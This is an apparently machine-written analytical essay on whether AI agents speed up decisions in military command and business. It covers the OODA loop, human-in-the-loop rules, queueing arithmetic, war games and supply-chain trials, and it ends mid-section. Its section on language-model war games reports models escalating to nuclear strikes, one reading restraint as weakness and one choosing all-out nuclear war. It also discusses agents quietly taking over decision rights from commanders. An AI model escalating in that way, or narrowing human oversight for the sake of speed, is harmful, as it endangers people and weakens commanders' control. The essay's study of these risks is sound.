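# How AI agents change the speed of decisions in military command and business operations

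## Decision cycles, AI agents and how speed is measured

A decision cycle is the sequence from noticing a situation to acting on it and seeing the result. A company goes through one when it settles a customer's complaint, and a military headquarters goes through one when it plans an air strike. Armed forces and companies are now giving parts of that sequence to AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools or data sources, without a human directing each step. The promise is that agents will shorten the cycle and thereby improve results. Whether a shorter cycle does improve results depends partly on how speed affects human checking and error.

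Public arguments about how AI agents affect decision speed often go wrong early because people quote a time without saying what they timed. Two ordinary decisions show how many different parts of a decision can be timed.

### A strike and a refund

Suppose a headquarters wants to stop an enemy factory from supplying weapons. The U.S. Air Force's targeting guide, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides the process into six phases. The joint force commander, who directs the units of all the services in the operation, sets the objective. Targeting specialists and intelligence analysts work out what the factory does, what it depends on and which part of it is worth hitting. National intelligence agencies check the intelligence, military lawyers advise on the law of war, and the staff rank the factory against other possible targets on a list. Planners match a weapon to the target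 and estimate the damage, including likely harm to nearby civilians. The commander approves all or part of the list, and staff in the air operations center write an air tasking order, which tells each unit what to fly and what to attack. Aircrews plan and carry out their missions. Analysts then try to establish whether the attack worked.

The targeting cycle takes days. Staff usually need 72 to 96 hours to build an air tasking order, which then runs for 24 hours. For targets found too late to include in an order, the Air Force has a compressed procedure (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) that may have to be completed in minutes. The "target" step, in which staff check restrictions, choose a weapon and obtain approval, can take the longest. The Air Force says the work is substantively the same in both cases and differs only in timing.

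A complaint to an online shop offers a commercial counterpart, though the details here are illustrative and firms differ. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. A support worker reads the message, opens the order, the payment and the courier's delivery record, and checks the claim against the returns policy and the customer's earlier claims. She chooses between a refund, a replacement and a refusal, and her supervisor has to agree above a certain sum. The finance department sends any refund. The firm learns only later whether the customer came back, or whether the kettle was broken at all. Reordering stock follows much the same steps. A planner sees the count fall, forecasts demand, picks a quantity and a supplier, gets a manager's signature, and finds out some weeks later whether the goods sold.

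These cases share a pattern often described as the OODA loop, which the American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd devised. The letters stand for observe (gather information), orient (make sense of it using experience and context), decide (choose what to do) and act (do it). The support worker observes when she opens the order and orients when she compares the claim with the policy. Boyd also claimed that the side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage, but the loop is a useful description whether or not he was right.

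Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that the loop describes one decision-maker's path and leaves out limits on who may authorise what and communication between levels of command. The factory example involves analysts, lawyers, planners, a commander and aircrews, and it may wait in a queue before each of them. Software that speeds up everyone's work does not by itself shorten these waits.

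### What an agent adds to a decision-support system

A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends them, while a person decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees, and places their contribution in the first three steps of Boyd's loop. The software sifts raw intelligence into a coherent picture, then generates and ranks courses of action, which are worked-out options put before a commander, stating which forces do what and when. People carry out the fourth step, acting.

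An agent can continue past that point. Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree: a system has more of it the more it pursues an assigned goal without step-by-step instructions, acts on its surroundings without a person in between, and adapts to circumstances nobody foresaw. The work can be routine, such as running a scheduled search or executing an email campaign, the examples given in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). In the kettle case, a decision-support system would show the support worker a fraud score and a suggested answer, then wait. An agent would read the complaint, query the courier's records, look up the policy, pay the refund and write to the customer.

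The two categories overlap because a decision-support system may contain agents, which is how the military now uses agents in publicly described cases. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a June 2026 press release from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". They say the agents do not autonomously select or strike targets. By their account, the agents observe, orient and draft options for a person to decide on.

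Some decisions may move from commanders to AI agents. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses which sources to query has acquired a decision right, because its choice determines what information the commander has to reason with. They describe a hypothetical planning system in which one agent receives a campaign objective, assigns supply, strike options and intelligence collection to three subordinate agents, and combines their answers into courses of action. It revises these as the situation changes, without being asked. Even if the system never fires a weapon, a commander who picks from its three best options has not seen the ones it dropped.

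Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, claimed in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee that the department's generative AI platform had deployed over 60,000 agents. His examples are querying the U.S. Code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict. Some of these agents may mainly answer reference questions rather than pursue a goal over several steps, so the number is weak evidence of how many military decisions involve agents.

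An agent can more easily carry a decision through to the final step in a firm than in military command. A mistaken $30 refund loses the firm only $30, and managers can require a person to review refunds above a set amount. Finding out how often firms do this would require checking their records.

### Human in the loop, human on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it is carried out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

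Decisions take longer when a person must approve each one than when a person only supervises the agent. If a clerk must release each refund and takes two minutes to read the case, every decision takes at least two minutes, and she can clear at most 30 an hour however fast the software is. A supervisor who watches a dashboard while the agent pays refunds adds no delay, but he has to notice a mistake before the money has gone, and he has less time to do so when the agent works faster.

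Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop depends partly on how people choose to use a machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American arms company Anduril. Anduril marketed the drone as having an operator on the loop, who could intervene in a mission that the drone could execute alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final call on each engagement, which means a human was in the loop.

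The Pentagon uses its own terms. A semi-autonomous weapon, which roughly matches a human in the loop, can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is closest to a human on the loop. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive, and according to the defence website War on the Rocks the omission was intentional. The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that only drafts target options seems to fall outside it, though Just Security considers the position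 of such planning agents unclear. The White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, and the definitions may change.

None of these labels measures how well a person supervises. Richard and colleagues warn against inferring oversight from an operator's presence alone. They argue that as a system adapts and delegates, the operator understands it less well, has less time to step in and has more to watch.

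### Latency, throughput and outcome

Claims about speed mix up four measures: latency, throughput, output and outcome. Latency is the time one decision takes from start to finish, but people use the word for both a single step and the whole cycle. Throughput is the number of decisions completed in a given time. Output is what the process produces, such as plans or targets struck. Outcome is whether the purpose was achieved and what harm was done.

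| Measure | Strike on the factory | Refund for the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Latency of one step | Time to draft target options | Time to check the claim against the policy |
| Latency of the whole cycle | From the first report on the factory to knowing whether the weapons stopped | From the complaint to knowing whether the firm settled it correctly |
| Throughput | Tasking orders issued per day | Claims settled per hour |
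| Outcome | Whether the factory stops supplying weapons, and at what harm | Whether honest customers get their money and false claims fail, and at what cost |

Latency and throughput can move independently. The Air Force usually has five tasking orders in progress at once: three in preparation, one in execution and at least one under assessment. A new order starts each day. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, relates the three quantities:

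items in progress = throughput × average latency

If a headquarters has five orders in progress and completes one a day, each order spends about five days in the system. The headquarters could double the number it completes each day by doubling its staff, and each order would still take about five days. So a report that a unit now handles twice as many targets is not evidence that any one decision got faster.

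A claim that an AI agent cuts decision time from "hours to seconds" may be true of only one step in the cycle. In a hypothetical strike that takes 96 hours, drafting the options takes 6 hours, checks and approval take 18, writing the order, preparing and flying take 48, and getting the first damage report takes 24. If an agent drafts the options in ten seconds, that step becomes 2,160 times faster, but the cycle still takes just over 90 hours, a saving of about 6 per cent. Even instant drafting could save no more than the original 6 hours, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. The cycle could even lengthen if the agent produces ten times as many options and the same few lawyers have to read them. It could also shrink a great deal if slow drafting had been holding up the other steps.

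Real claims seldom specify which part of the decision cycle became faster. Stanley said that American forces had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds" during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting across the Middle East command's area had fallen from weeks to hours. Both figures are an official's own claims, and he defined neither span. If synchronising takes hours and is part of the cycle, the seconds must refer to a smaller step, perhaps turning a detection into an option.

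Measured speed also depends on when timing stops. Air Force analysts can typically give a first estimate of physical damage one or two hours after the information reaches them, but an assessment of the whole target system, from which a commander learns whether the strike served its purpose, typically takes weeks to months. A measurement that stops at weapon release therefore covers a much shorter period than the decision cycle as defined above.

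Militaries have long distinguished output from outcome. The U.S. Air Force separates measures of performance, such as 100 sorties flown or 98 per cent of ordnance delivered, from measures of effectiveness, such as a weapons factory delivering nothing to the enemy for at least 48 hours. It cites as a caution the 1991 Gulf War, in which early attacks on key nodes cut off Iraq's electricity while destroying little civilian infrastructure. Planners then saw that much generating capacity remained, and forces went on to destroy many power plants. This increased output after the purpose had already been achieved, and it hampered civilian recovery after the war. By the same reasoning, Stanley's figure of more than 13,000 targets struck in Epic Fury is a measure of output.

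Decision tempo is how quickly an organisation completes its decision cycles, usually judged against an opponent, a competitor or the pace of events. A headquarters that cuts its cycle from five days to four gains no tempo on an enemy that cuts its own from four to two.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as when a faster side should gain, but not whether those assumptions hold in a given war or market. Simulations and war games can show how particular models or players behave in an invented crisis, but because nobody can be hurt, the results may not apply to a real one. Controlled trials, in which comparable people do the same task with and without the software, are the best evidence that the software caused a change in time or quality. However, they usually cover one task over a short period, and many of the systems tested are decision aids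 rather than agents.

Records of systems in use describe real work, but they seldom include a comparison group, and many of the military figures are claims by officials with programmes to defend. Surveys record what managers report, which may differ from what a log would show. A good case report can establish that a kind of failure happens and how it unfolded, but not how often it occurs.

Agents make it harder to predict performance in service from test results. Richard and colleagues note that an agent that retains memory between sessions changes from week to week, even if nobody has declared a change to it. Results from a trial in March may therefore no longer apply to the agent in use in June.

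## When faster decisions should help: the theory

The best-known argument for deciding quickly comes from aerial combat. The online essay *Non-Book Review* recounts how American F-86 pilots in the Korean War fought MiG-15s that, on paper, could climb, accelerate and turn better. John Boyd, the fighter pilot who devised the OODA loop, attributed the Americans' success to good training, a cockpit with a clear view and an aircraft that could switch faster from one manoeuvre to another. He saw a similar result in the 1970s, when the F-16 prototype easily beat a competitor that his own performance calculations had rated about equal. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) describes how he developed these observations into a general theory of war.

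### Boyd's argument

In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Air University's published collection of his briefings, Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than an adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's loop. He reasoned, roughly, that when one side acts, the other starts to make sense of the change, but the situation changes again before it can respond, so its response fits circumstances that no longer exist. After several such mismatches, the slower side's commanders can no longer form a picture that agrees with what they see. They overreact or underreact, units lose trust in one another, and the force stops working as a whole. Brown and Osinga add that early errors grow through feedback, so the faster side needs only an initial lead that the slower side cannot make up.

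Suppose a commander needs ten minutes to observe, orient and decide, while his enemy makes a new move every four minutes. By the time he acts, the enemy has moved twice more. If he needed only three minutes, he could act before the enemy's next move. Once the opponent is already responding to the wrong situation, the faster side may have little more to gain from speed.

In Brown and Osinga's account, the moves must also threaten the enemy physically, because confusion comes from combining that threat with surprise. They add that better information is useless to a force that cannot act on it. An AI agent that drafts fifty options in a minute does not confuse the enemy until a unit carries one out.

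Many readers took only the idea of speed from Boyd's theory. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, called "the shorter OODA loop always wins" a common over-simplification. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff came close to adopting this view in the 1990s, when they promised that American forces would achieve "OODA-loop dominance" by going through the loop much faster than their opponents.

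War on the Rocks' *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* revives this claim for AI agents. It predicts that a force equipped with agents will spot an enemy's plans, move first and leave enemy planners doubting their own competence. The article calls the first mover's advantage "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare". Its main illustration is an imagined scenario, and two of its three authors disclose that they are executives at Scale AI, which does substantial business with the Pentagon.

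### Why orientation may matter more than speed

As Brown and Osinga read him, Boyd did not think speed was decisive at every level. He treated orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they see, as the centre of the loop, because it shapes what they look for, which choices occur to them and how they interpret the results. If a headquarters misunderstands the enemy, halving its decision time will make it act on the same mistake sooner. Boyd's remedy was to bring together people with different backgrounds, who could compare several interpretations of a situation and drop the ones that failed.

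This matters for AI agents because they increasingly do part of the orienting. Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, coded 388 academic, military and institutional texts by theme. They argue that AI decision-support systems move people from deliberating to approving machine-generated options, and that judgment can suffer if people stop taking part in orienting and deciding. Coding texts can show what writers on the subject believe, but it doesn't measure whether anyone's judgment suffers.

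Boyd also wanted forces to vary their speed. An opponent can learn a steady rhythm, even a fast one. Grant Hammond, who introduces the Air University collection, says Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down. Boyd's associate Chuck Spinney warns in Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* that focusing on absolute speed can mislead because several opposing loops are interacting.

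The value of speed also depends on the level of command. A tank platoon has few things to watch and can adapt in minutes. A theatre headquarters has many more to watch, so it takes longer to observe and decide. Boyd wanted the fast rhythm of lower units to fit within the slower rhythm of higher ones, so that the whole force stayed coherent. Brown and Osinga say that success in national strategy depends more on alliances, political aims and the choice of how to fight. Agents that speed up tactical decisions therefore help where Boyd thought speed mattered most, but they can affect the war only through the slower levels above.

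Boyd also did not expect equipment to fix poor command. *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026 edition), a briefing he first drafted in 1982, lists fiascos such as the evacuation of Saigon and notes that institutions responded with more sensors, computers and communications. He preferred to build trust and shared experience, so that junior commanders could act on their own and units needed to tell each other less. Agents could support that design by helping junior commanders act alone, or undermine it by sending headquarters so much detail that senior officers are tempted to interfere.

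Other critics reject more of the theory. Thomas Hughes objected to its emphasis on speed in an essay against what he called "the cult of the quick". Critics consider speed relatively unimportant in insurgencies and other long wars. J. P. Storr argued that real headquarters have no single loop, since they make many decisions at several levels at once. He also argued that aircraft design is a weak basis for generalising about the command of large formations. James Hasik questioned Boyd's use of ideas from physics and mathematics to explain social conflict.

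Brown and Osinga reply to Storr that Boyd did describe layered loops running at different speeds, though they accept that he chose his historical cases selectively. Their defence makes Boyd's theory subtler but harder to test, because if a side can win by speeding up, slowing down or varying its rhythm, almost any victory can be made to fit afterwards. It is easier to test the narrower claim that, in a tactical fight, the side that keeps changing the situation faster will disorient the other.

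### Competitors and closing windows

Speed can help a company for two reasons. The first, which comes from Boyd, is that a firm may act before a competitor can work out what is happening. Boyd studied the carmaker Toyota closely, and according to Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean*, he wanted to understand how its production system let it operate inside the decision loops of much larger and better-financed American rivals.

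The essay *Initial Thoughts On Boyd* (2019) argues that the analogy holds only if a firm faces one or a few distinct rivals and moves faster than they can reorient. Speed is relative to those rivals, so developing a new product in a few weeks is fast if they take longer to understand and respond to it. In a financial market with thousands of participants, each trader responds to the combined activity of all the others, so no firm can get inside a rival's loop in Boyd's sense.

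The second reason is that an opportunity may lapse, so speed can help even when it doesn't confuse a rival. A shop has to reorder toys before Christmas, and a lender has to answer before the applicant accepts another offer. Most refund and stock decisions are probably of this kind, and the benefit of making them faster depends on how quickly a good decision loses value with delay. Whether companies that decide faster also perform better is a separate question, which researchers have to settle with data on actual firms.

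### What a faster step does to the whole cycle

Four small models, all with invented numbers, help to show when faster decisions are useful. The first builds on the 96-hour strike, in which near-instant drafting barely shortened the cycle. A decision passes through five stages: gathering information (60 minutes), analysis (120), drafting options (60), legal review (30) and approval (90). If an agent makes drafting 60 times faster, the total falls by 16 per cent, from 360 minutes to 301. Halving the analysis time instead would save 60 minutes, one minute more.

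Throughput may not improve at all. If each stage has one team that handles one case at a time, analysis still completes only one case every two hours after the drafting agent is introduced. The agent would be idle almost all the time. To complete more decisions, the organisation has to speed up analysis or add a second analysis team.

A slower partner can also be the bottleneck, so one team's faster decisions help little when an operation needs both teams. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) imagines two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as its system recommends a strike, while the other waits for human review. She expects the mismatch to delay the strike window, duplicate surveillance and waste fuel.

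The second model concerns the person who checks an agent's work. Suppose a reviewer clears 12 cases an hour on average, or one every five minutes. If cases arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, queueing theory gives a simple formula for a single reviewer:

average time in the system (hours) = 1 / (12 − cases arriving per hour)

At 8 cases an hour, a case spends an average of 15 minutes in the system, including 5 minutes of review. At 11 an hour, it spends 60 minutes. As arrivals approach 12 an hour, the average grows without limit, and at 12 it never reaches a stable value. The reviewer works at the same speed throughout, but random arrivals come in clusters, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear them. An agent that raises the number of cases from 8 to 11 an hour therefore increases output by more than a third but makes each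 case take four times as long.

Managers can pay for a second reviewer or ask the first to spend less time on each case. If she takes three minutes instead of five, she can clear 20 cases an hour. With 11 arriving each hour, the average time per case, including waiting, falls to under seven minutes, but the formula doesn't account for how many mistakes she will miss.

Kreps instead proposes sorting cases by the system's confidence. A force could act at once on high-confidence identifications, send medium-confidence ones to a person, and collect more information on the rest. In the model, if 3 of the 11 cases an hour bypass review, the reviewer again receives 8 an hour and the average time falls back to 15 minutes. But the cases that still reach the reviewer are likely to be the difficult ones. If they cut the reviewer's pace from 12 an hour to 9, the average time returns to 60 minutes. The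 scheme also depends on the high-confidence identifications being correct.

### More decisions, more errors

An organisation can lower its error rate and still make more errors if it makes more decisions. In the third model, people make 100 decisions with a 3 per cent error rate, which gives 3 errors. An agent makes 1,000 decisions with a 1 per cent error rate, which gives 10. The agent would need an error rate of 0.3 per cent to make only 3 errors.

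Whether the extra errors are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. The agent makes 893 more correct decisions than people did (990 compared with 97), but also 7 more errors. If every correct decision is worth the same, the faster arrangement is better as long as one error does less harm than the good done by about 128 correct decisions. Small refunds may well meet that condition, but strikes near civilians may not. The calculation also assumes that the extra 900 decisions were worth making.

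Software errors are often less scattered than the model assumes, because one fault can affect every case. If an agent with a faulty rule settles 100 claims an hour and nobody notices for three hours, it gets 300 claims wrong, while a clerk who misunderstands the same rule and settles 10 an hour gets 30 wrong in that time. So an organisation that makes decisions ten times faster has to notice faults ten times sooner to keep the damage from growing. *The OODA Loop and Lean* recounts how Toyota's production methods grew out of a device for this problem, a loom that stopped itself whenever a thread broke. A broken thread is easy to detect, but a wrong refund or a misidentified vehicle may look no different from a correct one.

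### When waiting is worth it

The last of the four models compares deciding now with learning more first. In it, a decision made after 1 minute is right 70 per cent of the time, and one made after 20 minutes is right 90 per cent of the time. A correct decision wins a prize that starts at 1 and halves at regular intervals. The expected gain is the chance of being right multiplied by the prize's remaining value.

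| The prize halves every | Decide after 1 minute | Decide after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 30 minutes | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Waiting is slightly better if the prize loses half its value every hour, but acting quickly is clearly better if it loses half every 30 minutes. The two choices are equally good when the value halves about every 52 minutes, so a planner who can't tell whether an opportunity will lose half its value in 30 minutes or in an hour doesn't know whether to hurry.

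A wrong decision often does harm as well as failing to win the prize, and the table leaves out that harm. Deciding early produces a mistake 30 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for waiting. Even when the prize halves every 30 minutes, waiting is the better choice if the harm from a mistake exceeds about 0.59 of the original prize. The same reasoning can favour an instant answer to a customer whose parcel is late and a slow answer to a radar contact that may be an airliner.

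An agent can also raise the expected gain by gathering information faster. If it gathers in 5 minutes the information that used to take 20, the decision-maker can wait for it before acting and be right 90 per cent of the time, while most of the prize remains. With a 30-minute half-life, the expected gain is then 0.80, better than either option in the table.

### When both sides speed up

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked at the Pentagon, worries about what happens when both sides speed up. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he asked whether automated forces could produce a "flash war", in which interactions move so fast that they escalate in ways people struggle to control. He compares this to the stock market, where algorithms trade in milliseconds and helped cause a sudden crash in 2010. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that regulators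 have since managed such risks with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock if its price moves too quickly. Battlefields have no circuit breakers, and two enemies have no common regulator who could halt them both.

Scharre thinks competition could push commanders to give up control even if they don't want to. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, cites former deputy defence secretary Bob Work, who asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made worse decisions, but faster.

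The figures from the waiting model suggest why this is hard to answer. Suppose the prize no longer shrinks, but goes to whichever of two rivals makes a correct decision first. If both are right at the same moment, they split it, and their mistakes are unrelated. One side's expected gain is then:

| | Rival waits 20 minutes | Rival decides after 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits 20 minutes | 0.495 | 0.27 |
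| This side decides after 1 minute | 0.70 | 0.455 |

Each side does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, but when both hurry, each ends up with less than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It disappears once a wrong decision does slightly more harm than the prize is worth, because waiting is then the better choice even against a fast rival. Leaders who believe the first correct move will win the war, and who give little thought to the harm a wrong one would do, are the most likely to remove people from the decision process.

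Speed alone doesn't make a conflict escalate, however. Imagine two automated systems that answer each other once a second. If every reply is 10 per cent stronger than the attack before it, the sixtieth reply, after one minute, is about 300 times as strong as the first attack. If every reply is 10 per cent weaker, the exchange has almost died out by then. Whether the conflict grows depends on the rules for responding, but faster replies let it go further before anyone can step in. The danger is that each side doesn't know the other's rules and may not have tested its own against them. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which also compares military AI with the 2010 crash, notes that interactions between algorithms and people, or among people alone, can also escalate quickly.

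The market comparison is weaker where forces have to move. A trade takes milliseconds, but a ship or an armoured brigade takes hours or days to arrive, which gives leaders time to telephone each other. Scharre's worry applies more directly to cyber operations, electronic jamming and air defence, where an exchange can end before an officer reads the first alert.

In theory, machine speed can also give people more time. If agents detect threats and prepare options sooner, commanders can spend longer considering those options. An automatic defence that stops an incoming missile may have a similar effect, because less damage puts leaders under less pressure to retaliate at once. The *War on the Rocks* article describes a similar scenario, in which agents revise war plans overnight and present the proposed changes to people in the morning. But the article also recommends that American forces use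 their early warning to move first, which would use up the time they had saved.

Whether people keep the extra time depends largely on who sets the deadline. Suppose an attack will arrive in 30 minutes and the staff need 25 to establish what is happening and draft a response. The commander has 5 minutes to think. If agents cut the staff work to 5 minutes, she has 25. If the enemy then uses its own agents to prepare an attack that arrives in 10 minutes, she is back to 5. Without agents, the attack would land before her staff had finished.

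## Simulations and war games with machine-speed players

Researchers can measure how much a delay worsens the outcome by running the same simulated situation twice and changing only the delay, which they can't do with a real battle or sales season. But the result holds only under the simulation's rules, and most simulations leave out the queues and approvals that take up much of a real decision cycle.

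### Late decisions and poor decisions

An agent may do badly at a fast task because it decides too late or because it decides wrongly. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, devised a way to tell these causes apart. They used a version of the shooting game Doom that advances 35 times a second, in ticks of about 29 milliseconds, whether or not the player has decided. The game repeats the player's last action until a new one arrives.

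Three players were tested in the same games. The first was a script that reads the enemies' exact positions and follows fixed aiming rules. The second was a small AI model that had learned to imitate the script. The third was the same script, but before every action it sent a request to the model's server, waited for the answer and discarded it, so it made the script's decisions with the model's delays. The plain script hit with 95.5 per cent of its shots, the waiting script with 86.8 per cent and the model with 80.0 per cent. Waiting lowered the hit rate by 8.7 percentage points, and the model's poorer decisions lowered it by another 6.8.

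The effect of waiting is surprising because the model typically answered in about 2 milliseconds, well within one tick. Tests often pause the game while the player decides and count only whole ticks of delay. Under that method, the model hit with 98.6 per cent of its shots, but in the same games running in real time it hit with only 83.8 per cent. Occasional slow responses and the computer running the test seem to have caused much of the drop. On a second computer that almost never missed a tick, waiting had no measurable effect, while the poorer decisions still lowered the hit rate by 5.6 points. A system's typical response time can therefore be a poor guide to how much delay will affect its performance in use.

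The two faults also need different remedies. Retraining the model on situations from its own play cut the loss from poor decisions from 8.6 points to 4.5 in one test, but did not reduce the waiting. The best rate of decision also depended on the scene. In the shooting game, holding each action for two ticks cut accuracy by 59 points. In another scene, where the player runs down a corridor, the model scored higher when it held each action for four ticks than when it made a new decision every tick.

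Shin and colleagues then simulated a factory conveyor. Each part reaches a diverter 400 milliseconds after a camera records it, and if no decision has arrived, the part passes. A perfectly accurate script incurred no penalty for delays of up to 380 milliseconds, so making it faster within that limit brought no benefit. The trained model let through 11.2 per cent of defective parts even with no added delay. From 400 milliseconds on, both let every part pass and their costs were identical, so the script's greater accuracy no longer helped. In the earlier waiting model the reward shrinks gradually with delay, but here it disappears at a fixed deadline. An organisation needs to know which kind of task it has before it spends money on speed.

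The accurate script also needs a margin of time to allow for variation in the delay. When the delay varied at random by up to 50 milliseconds either way, the script was late for 30 per cent of parts at an average delay of 360 milliseconds.

The trained model was far smaller than the language models that run most current agents. The language models the team tried in the shooting game were much slower and played far worse. The numbers apply to two simulated settings and two computers. Two of the four authors work for the institute that developed the model. The waiting script is more useful than the numbers because other researchers can use the same method to slow down any reliable decision-maker.

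### RAND's war game on machines and deterrence

Unlike a conveyor, an enemy tries to work out what a decision means. RAND, an American research organisation, explored this problem in its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It used a war game set in a future East Asian conflict between China and the United States and its allies, in which both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems.

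A December 2020 article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the game's moves. American and Japanese ships held exercises with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, the fleet withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

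RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves better supports misunderstanding as a cause. The Americans couldn't interpret a blockade that a machine had designed, and China may have thought it risked little by destroying unmanned equipment. RAND didn't run a comparison game with slower machines, so it couldn't separate the effects of speed and confusion. It called the work exploratory. The published summary doesn't identify the players, although a war game's result depends heavily on who takes part.

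RAND suggested that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can intervene and a lost drone gives less reason to retaliate than a lost crew. It expected the most danger when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. In the game, the allies were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the riskier one, yet China kept the initiative and largely determined when the conflict escalated. Players also switched systems to a different level of autonomy to show resolve.

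An opponent may behave differently simply because it knows a machine is deciding. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the team playing China moved more aggressively against an American security council led by AI. But Americans played the Chinese side, and the institute acknowledges that the players may have attributed their own way of thinking to China.

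### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London ran war games without human players. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, 12 with a stated deadline and 9 without. On each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions on a scale the models couldn't see, on which 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 a full strategic exchange.

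A deadline changed GPT-5.2's play more than the other models'. Without one, it lost all four of its games, and its median peak escalation level was 175, which means nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median rose to 900. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every deadline game. Claude escalated to about the same level in both conditions, but its win rate fell from 100 per cent without a deadline to 33 per cent with one. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

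These deadlines were set in turns, however, which have no fixed length, so a model with two turns left had few moves remaining but no less time to consider each one. The experiment is therefore evidence about what players do when defeat is about to become final, and it doesn't show whether quicker decisions cause escalation. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a struggle for a regime's survival, and he accepts that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the story. He argues that the deadline is the likelier cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

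The simulation also included accidents, in which a chance event replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. Only the affected player knew it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear exchanges happened this way, after it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, by the fourth turn of its game. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing.

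League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They gave AI players a border dispute between nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They began using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

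League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in its goals and its free-form moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose running one model through a few hundred games while varying each feature separately. The deadline would be worth varying too. A deadline that makes a loss permanent may push a player much as an order to win does, because both make waiting look like defeat.

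### Agents in the beer game

Business schools have used the beer game since the 1960s to teach how a supply chain goes wrong. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain, and pays for unsold stock and for orders it can't fill. Shipments typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. When demand rises slightly, the retailer orders a little extra, the wholesaler adds more to its own order, and the factory may receive a huge order followed by none.

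This growth in order swings is called the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, measures it as the ratio of variability between neighbouring stages. If each of the three links between the four businesses doubled the variability, the factory's orders would swing eight times as much as the retailer's.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the four players with AI agents and compared their results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played over the previous three years. With the most successful combination of model, instructions, shared data and spending limits, the agents' average costs over 30 games were as much as 80 per cent lower than the students'. A firm that installs an ordinary agent therefore shouldn't expect the same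 result. If the students played under the usual rule against sharing information, the agents' access to shared data also explains part of the gap.

The choice of model mattered most. Without shared information, many older models ran up costs roughly ten times those of the human teams, and some broke basic ordering rules in over a quarter of cases. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent. Older models could still perform well when a central program collected selected data from the whole chain and passed it to the agents. Sharing information also helps people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue in which shared inventory data reduced the swings but did not end them.

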